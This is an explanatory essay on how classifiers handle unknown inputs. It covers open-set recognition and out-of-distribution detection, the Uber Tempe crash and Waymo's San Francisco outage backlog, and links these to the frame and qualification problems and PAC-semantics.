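*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that moving far enough from the training data has much the same effect as doubling the scores. The theorem applies to networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

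1. As long as the same units output zero, each raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into regions, and within each region f(x) = Vx + a. V and a contain fixed numbers, with one row for each class.
2. There are finitely many regions, and a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. If we multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α, the result eventually enters a region and stays there.
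3. From then on the scores are αVx + a, so the gap between the leading class and any other grows with α.
4. Softmax depends on these gaps, so confidence in the leading class approaches 100%.

The theorem requires that no region's V has two identical rows, because identical rows could keep two classes tied however far x is scaled up. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. The result also holds only for "almost any" x, since two classes can tie exactly in a few special directions.

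The theorem also requires that inputs can grow without limit, a condition that matters more for photographs. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. To test what happens in practice, they multiplied images of random noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images, but when they were moved back into the permitted range, four ordinary classifiers still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of them.

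Softmax alone doesn't cause high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each class's score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each of three classes a probability of about one third. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and called obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

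### Adding "unknown" to the list

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formally defined the task of recognising some classes and rejecting everything else. They contrasted it with systems that make "closed world assumptions", Reiter's term. The phrase became common. Denzler's slides *Open Set Recognition*, which cite the 2013 paper, include the heading "From closed world assumption to open set recognition", and *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* applies the term to classifiers that match every input to a known class.

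Scheirer and colleagues measured how open a task is with

openness = 1 − √[2 · training classes / (test classes + target classes)]

The target classes are those the system has to identify. If a system is trained on three classes, has to identify those three and is tested on no others, openness is 0. Openness rises to 32% if the test contains ten classes in total, and to 92% if it contains a thousand. The measure counts unknown classes but does not consider how closely they resemble the known ones.

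Their main example is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. Everything on one side counts as a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training data, and this may include a raccoon. They called the space far from known examples open space, and defined a risk:

open space risk = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog")

Their method balances this risk against errors on the training data. It adds a second boundary and classifies only inputs between the two as dogs. This excludes the raccoon in their example, but the space between two flat boundaries still extends infinitely in other directions.

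Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced softmax with a function called OpenMax, which includes an "unknown" class and relies on the pattern of all the raw scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually gets high scores for other sharks and for whales too, but low ones for baseballs. An image that gets a high score for "hammerhead" without the rest of that pattern is suspicious.

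1. For each class, average the raw scores over the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a statistical curve to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, use the curves to estimate how unusual its distance is from each of the highest-scoring classes, and reduce their scores accordingly.
4. Give the amount removed to "unknown", and apply softmax to the enlarged list.
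5. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

Suppose the fox scores 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse, and its pattern is so unlike the average cat's that OpenMax removes 70% of the cat score. The scores are now 1.8 for cat, 2 for dog, 1 for horse and 4.2 for unknown. "Unknown" gets a probability of about 80%, so the system rejects the image.

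Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 photographs from 360 other categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people can't recognise but networks classify with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It did especially well on the fooling images. But Bendale and Boult warned that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one, such as another species of shark, because the pattern of scores may be almost the same.

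### Three detectors and what they assume

OpenMax combines a confidence threshold with a measure of distance, and researchers also use each of these separately. A third approach models the known data directly.

The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest softmax probability for each image. Engineers run the classifier on held-out images of known classes and set a threshold that this probability exceeds for, say, 95% of them. The detector then flags any later image whose highest probability is below the threshold. This method assumes that the classifier will spread its probability across several known classes when shown an unknown object. It would probably miss the fox that scored 97.6% for "cat".

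In their survey *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult and colleagues state the objection as "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier can assign high confidence to an object of an unknown class. It can also have low confidence in an object of a known class, which may then be mistaken for an unknown. For example, a blurred photograph of an animal could show a cat or a dog, both of which are known classes.

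Distance detectors use the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before the raw scores. For each class c, engineers calculate the average features μ_c of its training images. They also calculate a table Σ of how much the features vary and how they vary together. If e(x) is the list of features for a new image, its squared distance from the nearest class is

d(x) = the smallest value, over all c, of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

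The score d(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between each feature's value and its mean against the feature's usual variation. If the features vary independently, a gap of 3 adds 9 to d(x) when the feature has a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 when the standard deviation is 3. The detector flags images for which d(x) is too large. This method depends on the features that separate the known classes also taking unusual values for unknown objects.

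This assumption can fail in a simple case. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The distance detector scored 0.537 on AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unknown image as more suspicious than a random known one. Guessing would score 0.5.

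The third detector ignores the class labels and estimates p(x | known), the probability density of an image under the training distribution. It flags improbable images, on the assumption that unknown objects produce them. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(unknown | x) / P(known | x) = [p(x | unknown) / p(x | known)] · [P(unknown) / P(known)]

A perfect model of the known data supplies only one of the four quantities on the right.

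Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with inputs that are single numbers. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unknown inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A correct model of the known inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although −2 almost certainly comes from the known group. If we deliberately centre the model far to the left of 0, it rates large positive numbers as the most unusual, which is the best order for detecting these unknown inputs. This wrong model has an AUROC of about 0.92, compared with about 0.86 for the correct one. It would perform terribly, however, if the unknown inputs were centred on −2.

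### Unknowns close to the known classes and far from them

Researchers call an unknown class near if it resembles the known ones and far if it doesn't. Hein and colleagues showed why the distinction matters in experiments from 2018. They set each confidence threshold so that 95% of known images passed, then counted how many unknown images also passed. They repeated the test after also training the network to be unsure about noise images, including noise adjusted to produce high confidence.

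| Known classes | Unknown images | Passed, ordinary training | Passed, after training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 37% | 31% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 12% | 0.3% |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | Photographs from 100 other classes | 72% | 71% |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | Classrooms | 67% | 68% |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | House numbers | 78% | 12% |

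Training on noise helped greatly with clothing and house numbers, but hardly at all with unknowns that share more structure with the known images. It didn't raise the error rate on the ten known classes. Judging by eye how far an image is from the known classes can be misleading. House numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles, yet before the training on noise they were accepted as known more often than anything else in the table.

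Larger networks have not removed the problem. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 14 models of several designs, treating ImageNet's 1,000 classes as known. With thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, detectors based on raw scores or softmax also accepted over 60% of unknown images, on average across several datasets. Some unknowns were much harder to detect than others, and on one class of striped textures, which contains no object, these detectors did about as well as guessing.

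As with the screening model in the town, most alarms are false when unknown objects are rare. If one image in a hundred shows an unknown object, and the detector flags 40% of those images and 5% of the rest, fewer than one alarm in thirteen is correct.

For a near unknown, Li and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the 1,000 known classes. They estimated the best result that any detector could get from a network's features by training a linear classifier on both known and unknown images, though a real detector wouldn't have the unknown ones. Even with the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC of 1. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong because a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses. But real detectors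 did worse still, and the gap shrank only slowly as networks grew.

### A different question

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause, which is that the detectors don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. A confidence threshold checks whether the model is uncertain about which known label to assign, and a distance detector checks whether the image's features are far from those in training. Either method can still be useful if its results usually match the correct answer about the image's distribution, so the criticism depends on how often they differ and whether anyone can make them agree.

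A classifier's confidence can also be low for images of known classes, because many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes and more than one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of confidence-based detectors fell to about 0.6. Lowering the confidence threshold would accept more of these photographs, but also more images of unknown objects.

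Better features can improve the detectors, but engineers can't know which features to keep without knowing what the unknown will be. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features that best separated the known images from a particular unknown dataset, the distance detector's AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at detecting both textures and images of plants and animals. Adding the confidence and distance scores together helped some networks with textures, but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

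Another reply uses underspecification by training an ensemble, a group of networks, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of an unknown object. But this disagreement reflects how little the data determine the model, so it should shrink as training data accumulate, even though the world contains as many unknown objects as before. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which estimates the range of models compatible with the data, on images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection of unknown objects got worse as they added training examples.

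The most direct remedy is to give the classifier an extra class, "anything else", and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was poor at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class works for things that resemble the examples engineers have to choose for it.

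They can instead train the network to be uncertain about a wide range of outside images. In the 2025 tests, this improved detection on most of the datasets, though not on handwritten digits. But it reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. Such training makes the network less certain about unfamiliar images, but a hospital with a new scanner needs it to recognise the same disease in images that look different. Li and colleagues therefore recommend deciding first whether a system should handle a shift or flag it.

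That distinction weakens one of their own examples. They took a language model that classifies how two sentences are related, with 96.3% accuracy, and tested it on two other datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar items, more than 95% of items from the first dataset, SNLI, and 92% from the second passed as familiar. SNLI uses the same three answers as the training data, so a classifier that accepts its items may be doing what its users want. The second dataset poses a different task, so accepting its items is a clearer failure.

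The criticism is strongest against the hope that a detector can work for any unknown object without assumptions about it. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. A detector can also be useful if engineers have tested it on the kinds of unknown object they expect. Like the stress tests for underspecified models, these tests don't support firm conclusions about an object that nobody thought to include.

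### Models that answer in words

A chat assistant that accepts photographs has no fixed list of object classes. It can write "fox", describe an animal it can't name, or say that it doesn't know. The model still uses softmax at each step to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text. It has to choose some piece each time, but a series of pieces can form the answer "I don't know", which the classifier of cats, dogs and horses could never produce.

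A model that can write a refusal may still fail to write one when it should, as Wu and colleagues showed for text by giving models impossible requests. Likewise, an assistant trained mostly on confident captions may call an unfamiliar animal by the name of a familiar one.

A confidence threshold is also harder to interpret when the model answers in free text. Suppose a model gives the answer "cat" a probability of 40%, "kitten" 35% and "tabby" 20%. The highest probability is only 40%, although answers that mean some kind of cat total 95%. A detector would have to group answers by meaning before it could separate uncertainty about the animal from uncertainty about the wording. Grouping would still not solve the original problem, because the model could give the cat answers an equally high total when the photograph shows a kind of animal that was absent from its training data.

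Users can also restore the closed list. If somebody asks whether a photograph of a fox shows a cat, a dog or a horse, the assistant has to reject all three options to answer correctly. It can't do that if its answer goes to a program that accepts only one of those three words.

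## The Tempe crash of 2018: a pedestrian the software did not allow for

An automated car has to predict where an object will go as well as recognise what it is. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

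The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

### From first detection to impact

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of continuing along it. An object labelled "other" was given no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

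| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | none |
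| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency recognised, braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alarm, plan to slow gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The predicted path kept returning to "standing still" because the software treated an object with a new label as a new object. The sensors had been recording Herzberg's positions for several seconds, but after each change of label the software ignored the earlier positions when predicting her path. Whenever a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicted that she would travel along the lane she was crossing.

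The software could have predicted Herzberg's path much better from the positions it discarded. At 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central reservation. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left of the two through lanes, which began about 20 feet from that kerb, judging by the road's dimensions, so she was walking at roughly 6 feet per second. The lane was 13.6 feet wide, so at that pace she would reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The software recorded an object partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

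The software also gave pedestrians no goal if they were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, attributes the missing label to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. This is hard to reconcile with the board's description of the software, which used goals after it had labelled an object. The final report also states that the software could identify pedestrians, and calls identification a challenging task for any such system. The software probably failed in two separate ways, by not recognising a pedestrian and by having no goal for a pedestrian crossing there.

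### Braking and the operator

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked up to its limits if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

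The one-second delay probably mattered less than the failed predictions. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking for all of that time within Uber's limits could have slowed it by only ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph, so it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and could have stopped in about 140 feet within the same limits.

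Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the result. The same model of Volvo, approaching a dummy with a bicycle, either avoided it or slowed substantially.

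The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. The board listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

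Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

### Which causes were gaps in a list?

The list of possible pedestrian goals is the clearest case of a closed list. It did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so the software did not allow for this unless the person's movement suggested it. As with a timetable, leaving something out is safe only if it doesn't happen, and Uber had good evidence that people did cross away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. McCarthy's hawk was an obstacle that nobody had thought of, but Uber already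 knew that pedestrians might cross this way.

The rule about tracking history lacked a qualification. Discarding an object's past is reasonable if a new label means that a different object has appeared, but not if the software has reclassified the same object. This gap made it more dangerous that the software, like the default for the frame problem, treated an object without a goal or a history as staying where it was. Herzberg's earlier positions showed that she was moving, but the software discarded them each time it changed her label.

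The software had a "pedestrian" class and a label for unknown objects, which the classifier of cats and dogs lacked, so the changing labels themselves were not an example of an omitted qualification or a closed list. The label for unknown objects didn't protect Herzberg, because the next step treated those objects as stationary. Her case may have been off-distribution if the training data contained few people pushing bicycles at night, but the NTSB doesn't describe those data.

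Uber's engineers deliberately limited emergency braking and switched off Volvo's system, so these choices don't fit either category.

The operator's role is harder to classify. Uber's plan for emergencies worked only if she was watching the road. Uber had recognized this condition, since it had banned phones at the wheel and told operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The failure was that nobody reliably checked whether operators followed these rules. A longer list of conditions would not have helped, though a second operator or an alarm for inattention might have. Weak safety management helps explain why Uber left known risks without adequate safeguards, but it is not a logical gap of either kind.

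After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals its software could assign to a pedestrian, and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. It removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to increase four times as fast, and left Volvo's system on. It also restored the second operator and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person driving looked away for several seconds.

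Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking in time to prevent the crash. The new version included changes besides the new goal and the preserved history, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible. It also recognised her correctly, so the test doesn't show whether those two changes would have been enough if her label had kept changing.

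### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

A gap can also remain when engineers have prepared for the situation itself. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and disabled many traffic signals. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross.

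Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may ask for a confirmation check before crossing at a dark traffic signal. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stood waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

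Requests for help go to remote assistants. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 of them for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose that all 70 are available, that each check takes one minute, and that a car needs one after every five minutes of driving. With 200 cars in the dark area, an assistant is nearly always free, so a car waits for about a minute. The assistants can answer at most 70 requests a minute, so with 800 cars, each car gets an answer about every 11.4 minutes and spends more than six of those minutes standing still.

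The timings in this example are invented, but 800 is close to the real number of cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area. The site also reported that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages. Some accounts gave a similar figure as the number of stalled cars, but if only about 800 cars entered the area, some must have stopped more than once.

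The failed condition was that somebody would be free to answer promptly. This depended on how many cars were sending requests at the same time, so a test of one car at one dark signal would probably have succeeded. The failure was foreseeable, however, because a large power cut darkens many signals at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

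The same surge delayed answers on Waymo's phone line for emergency services. One San Francisco dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

More assistants would not have solved every problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, and a car without a connection can't get help however many people are on duty. Some taxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, pointed out that freeing one car might require moving another first, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

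Waymo says a backlog caused most of the stoppages, but outsiders can't fully check this. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

Waymo's main technical change was to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents, trained more of its emergency-line staff, and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. If the cars request fewer human checks, a backlog is less likely, but they will also cross some junctions without a check that Waymo once considered a sensible precaution.

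## How closely the old problems match the new ones

The software in Tempe had an incomplete list of pedestrian goals, and may also have encountered a sight that was rare in its training data. Several researchers have connected these two kinds of failure, but some make much stronger claims than others.

### Who has drawn the link

*Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (Horvitz, 2008), a presidential address to the AI research association AAAI, discussed the limits of closed-world reasoning. Logicians call a system open-world if it allows for facts it doesn't record. Horvitz also required its design to allow for gaps in its descriptions and inferences. By his definition, an open-world booking system would have to allow for the possibility that the best way to travel is one it has no word for, such as the train. This extends Reiter's idea without equating closed-world reasoning with distribution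 shift.

A more specific connection comes from Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the printed version of a 2016 address to the same association. Dietterich asked why engineers can't simply build complete models of the world, and gave two reasons. The first consists of the qualification and ramification problems, and he even used the potato in the tailpipe. The second is a rough summary of learning theory:

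error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

By this rule, a model ten times as complex needs about ten times as much data to reach the same error rate. Even if someone could list every condition that matters, there would be too few examples to learn all their effects.

Dietterich concluded that every AI system has to act on an incomplete model. He described how trained models fail when the data in deployment differ from the training data, and noted that learning theory gives guarantees only when the two distributions are the same. In his argument, the old problems explain why models are incomplete, and distribution shift is one way this incompleteness causes harm.

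Fauriat (2026) goes furthest in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, arguing that failures in engineering, statistics and machine learning share one structure. In his account, every prediction rests on a finite set of conditions that someone chose beforehand, and the analysis omits anything outside that set, so the error bars don't account for it. He calls distribution shift "the operational name for exactly this". He uses "frame problem" in its wider sense, about relevance, which in statistics becomes the question of which variables X₁, …, Xₖ to use when predicting Y.

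Fauriat discloses that Anthropic's Claude generated the prose of his article, which he acknowledges is ironic because the article warns against too much automated reasoning. He says he chose the direction, had developed the underlying view before he used any such tool, and stands by the final version. The disclosure doesn't make the argument wrong. Because the article is a review with no new experiment or theorem, its claim that these failures are one problem depends entirely on how well the argument fits the cases.

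Amodei and colleagues were more cautious. They remarked that side effects seem related to the frame problem, but they put side effects and distribution shift in separate categories. They attributed side effects to a wrong objective, which would cause them even with perfect learning and infinite data, and failures under distribution shift to poor data or an inadequate model. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) brings the two categories closer by treating bad behaviour under distribution shift as a kind of faulty specification. Designers often don't consider which unfamiliar situations an agent will meet, and those who do must still specify which ones it should handle. This problem is close to McCarthy's complaint about lists of preconditions.

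### Rules that hold most of the time

The best formal link between the two fields is PAC-semantics, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 2000. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from his earlier theory of learning. A program that learns rules from examples will learn some that have exceptions, and in ordinary logic a rule with an exception is false. Valiant wanted a weaker standard that such rules could meet.

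Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, gives the definition. Let x be a complete description of one occasion, made up of yes-or-no facts, and let D be the probability distribution from which occasions come. A rule R is (1−ε)-valid under D if

P(R is true of x) ≥ 1 − ε

A rule that fails on one occasion in a thousand is 99.9% valid.

Programs can still use ordinary deduction with such rules, but the errors add up. Suppose a conclusion follows from twenty rules, each of which fails 0.5% of the time. The conclusion can be false only when at least one rule fails, which happens at most 20 × 0.5% = 10% of the time. The actual figure is 0.5% if all twenty rules always fail together, about 9.5% if they fail independently, and 10% if no two ever fail at once. Juba proves that the sum is the best possible guarantee without more information about D, provided that none of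 the rules follows from the others.

Fauriat describes the same loss in engineering projects. A specialist in heat passes a prediction to a specialist in structures, who treats it as a fixed input, and the uncertainty drops out at each step.

Juba applies the definition to both the frame problem and the qualification problem. He writes that Reiter's successor state axioms fully capture "a toy domain at best". But the rule that a telephone stays where it is unless somebody moves it is right nearly every time, so it can be (1−ε)-valid for a small ε. This gives a precise meaning to calling a default "usually right". A plan based on such rules may fail for a reason nobody anticipated, yet still be useful in ordinary circumstances.

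It also makes the default testable. If the examples are complete and independent, about 18,500 are enough to estimate any rule's validity to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even if nobody knows why the rule failed when it did.

Incomplete examples are harder to learn from. In *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019), each fact in an example can be true, false or unknown. Suppose a rule fails in 1% of cases, but only one in twenty of those failures is recorded. A random example then shows a failure with probability 0.05%, and 1,000 examples have about a 61% chance of showing none. If every failure were recorded, that chance would be about one in 23,000. Like the closed-world assumption, this kind of learning depends on how complete the data are.

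PAC-semantics has two weaknesses as an account of the old problems. The first is that, in logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. In a hospital where one patient in 10,000 has cholera, the rule "if a patient has cholera, the patient needs tetracycline and nothing else" is therefore at least 99.99% valid, even if it is wrong for every cholera patient. So a rule can have high validity and still contain the kind of error that McCarthy found in MYCIN.

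The second is that validity is an average over occasions, so it doesn't show what to conclude once somebody learns that the battery is dead. Reiter designed his defaults for this. Michael (2014), in *Simultaneous Learning and Prediction*, combines the two approaches by having a program learn both rules and the order in which to apply them. For example, a rule that a high fever near a swamp suggests malaria can override one that a high fever in winter suggests flu. A direct observation, such as a negative test, overrides any rule.

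Michael measures soundness by the share of cases in which the program's conclusions match the facts. Logicians usually call a conclusion sound if it agrees with the knowledge base. By their standard, it was sound to conclude from the first car knowledge base that a car with a dead battery would start.

### How an omitted condition becomes a shift

How often a rule holds depends on the distribution as well as the rule. Suppose the rule that turning the key starts the engine is right 99.9% of the time in one town, where blocked tailpipes are rare enough to ignore. In another town, where pranksters have blocked three tailpipes in ten, the same rule is right only 0.7 × 99.9% of the time, or about 70%.

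Let x be the information that the rule or trained model uses, let y be whether the engine starts, and let z be a condition that x leaves out, here whether the tailpipe is blocked. Then

P(y | x) = sum of P(y | x, z) · P(z | x) over every value of z

The first factor is the same in both towns, because a car with a clear tailpipe starts 99.9% of the time and one with a blocked tailpipe never starts. Only the second factor, the frequency of blocked tailpipes, differs. But anyone who leaves out z sees a change in P(y | x), so the relation between turning the key and starting the engine appears to be different in the second town.

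If somebody adds the tailpipe to x, the rule becomes "if someone turns the key and the tailpipe is clear, the engine starts". This rule is right 99.9% of the time in both towns. The inputs are still distributed differently in the two towns, but the difference no longer affects the rule's accuracy. In this example, the original rule fails because it omits the tailpipe, which is the qualification problem, and because the frequency of blocked tailpipes changes between the towns, which is distribution shift.

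The formula also shows where Fauriat overstates his case. An omitted condition appears in the data as part of the error rate. The 0.1% of failures in the first town includes dead batteries and every other obstacle, whether or not anyone has thought of it. But that rate gives no indication of how often those obstacles will occur elsewhere. Fauriat's claim holds better for events that never occur in the data. He gives the traditional example of a turkey that grows more confident each morning that it will be fed, and is most confident on the morning before the holiday.

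Engineers also can't rely on the inputs to look different when the right answers change. In the pranksters' town, the cars, the keys and the weather may all be the same as in the first town. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical counterexample in which the inputs move by an arbitrarily small amount but the right answers change. So a small distance between two sets of inputs guarantees nothing about the error unless something also limits how the answers can change.

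The definition of validity also implies that if a rule has even one possible exception, it always fails under the distribution that contains only that exception. A rule is therefore safe under every possible shift only if it has no exceptions, and the qualification problem is the claim that useful rules about the world always have some.

The man at the river who kept objecting to the missionaries' plan always picked a case in which it would fail. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls it adversarial shift when somebody chooses inputs to cause errors. Random tests offer limited protection against this, because an adversary needs to find only one failure, and if one case in a thousand fails, 1,000 random tests have about a 37% chance of finding none.

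### Each problem without the other

An omitted condition can cause a failure even when the distribution hasn't shifted. In the first town, a driver with a dead battery turns the key and nothing happens. Somebody calculated the 99.9% from this same distribution, and the figure is accurate. McCarthy would call this a missing precondition, whereas a machine learning researcher would count it as part of the expected error. The classifier's failures on rare foggy photographs were also part of its expected error until somebody took it to the coast.

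There can also be a shift when no condition is missing. This can happen when P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is v²/200, where v is its speed in kilometres per hour, and that nothing else matters. Engineers who have data only from 20 to 40 km/h draw a straight line through the values at the two ends:

predicted distance = 0.3v − 4

| Speed | Actual braking distance | Prediction |
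|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 m | 2 m |
| 30 km/h | 4.5 m | 5 m |
| 40 km/h | 8 m | 8 m |
| 120 km/h | 72 m | 32 m |

The line is accurate to within half a metre in town, but it is 40 metres short on a motorway. Speed is the only relevant variable and the engineers included it, so they have no precondition to add. They need either data from faster roads or a curve in place of the line.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) points out that a shift can cause errors even when the new distribution contains no new kinds of cases. A model may have learned a bias in its original data, like the hospital's X-ray label, and that bias misleads it more often once the mix of cases changes.

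### Four pairs compared

The qualification problem is one of several old problems that resemble newer ones. The table pairs four of them with their nearest modern counterparts and applies the same tests to each.

| Problem | Does its definition refer to a distribution? | What happens in an unforeseen case | Can anyone measure the error rate? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted qualification | no | a false conclusion, or none if the rule requires proof of every condition | yes, from a record of attempts | state the condition |
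| Distribution shift | yes | usually a confident answer | yes, with labelled data from the new setting | new data, new weights or a different model |
| Unstated non-change | no | no conclusion, or a false one if the axioms omit a cause of change | yes, from records of what follows each action | one axiom for each fluent |
| Side effects of a reward | no | the agent does the damage | only for damage that somebody has chosen to count | penalise change, or infer what people want |
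| Closed-world assumption | no | a definite "no" | yes, by checking a sample of missing entries | record the fact, or allow "unknown" |
| Unknown class | in part | usually a known label, often with high confidence | only for unknown objects that engineers have collected | add the class, or allow rejection |
| Several minimal logical models | no | no conclusion, or whichever one the program reaches first | no, because the question is which conclusion the writers intended | add causal axioms |
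| Underspecification | yes | an answer that depends on the random seed | yes, for each stress test | add a requirement that separates the models |

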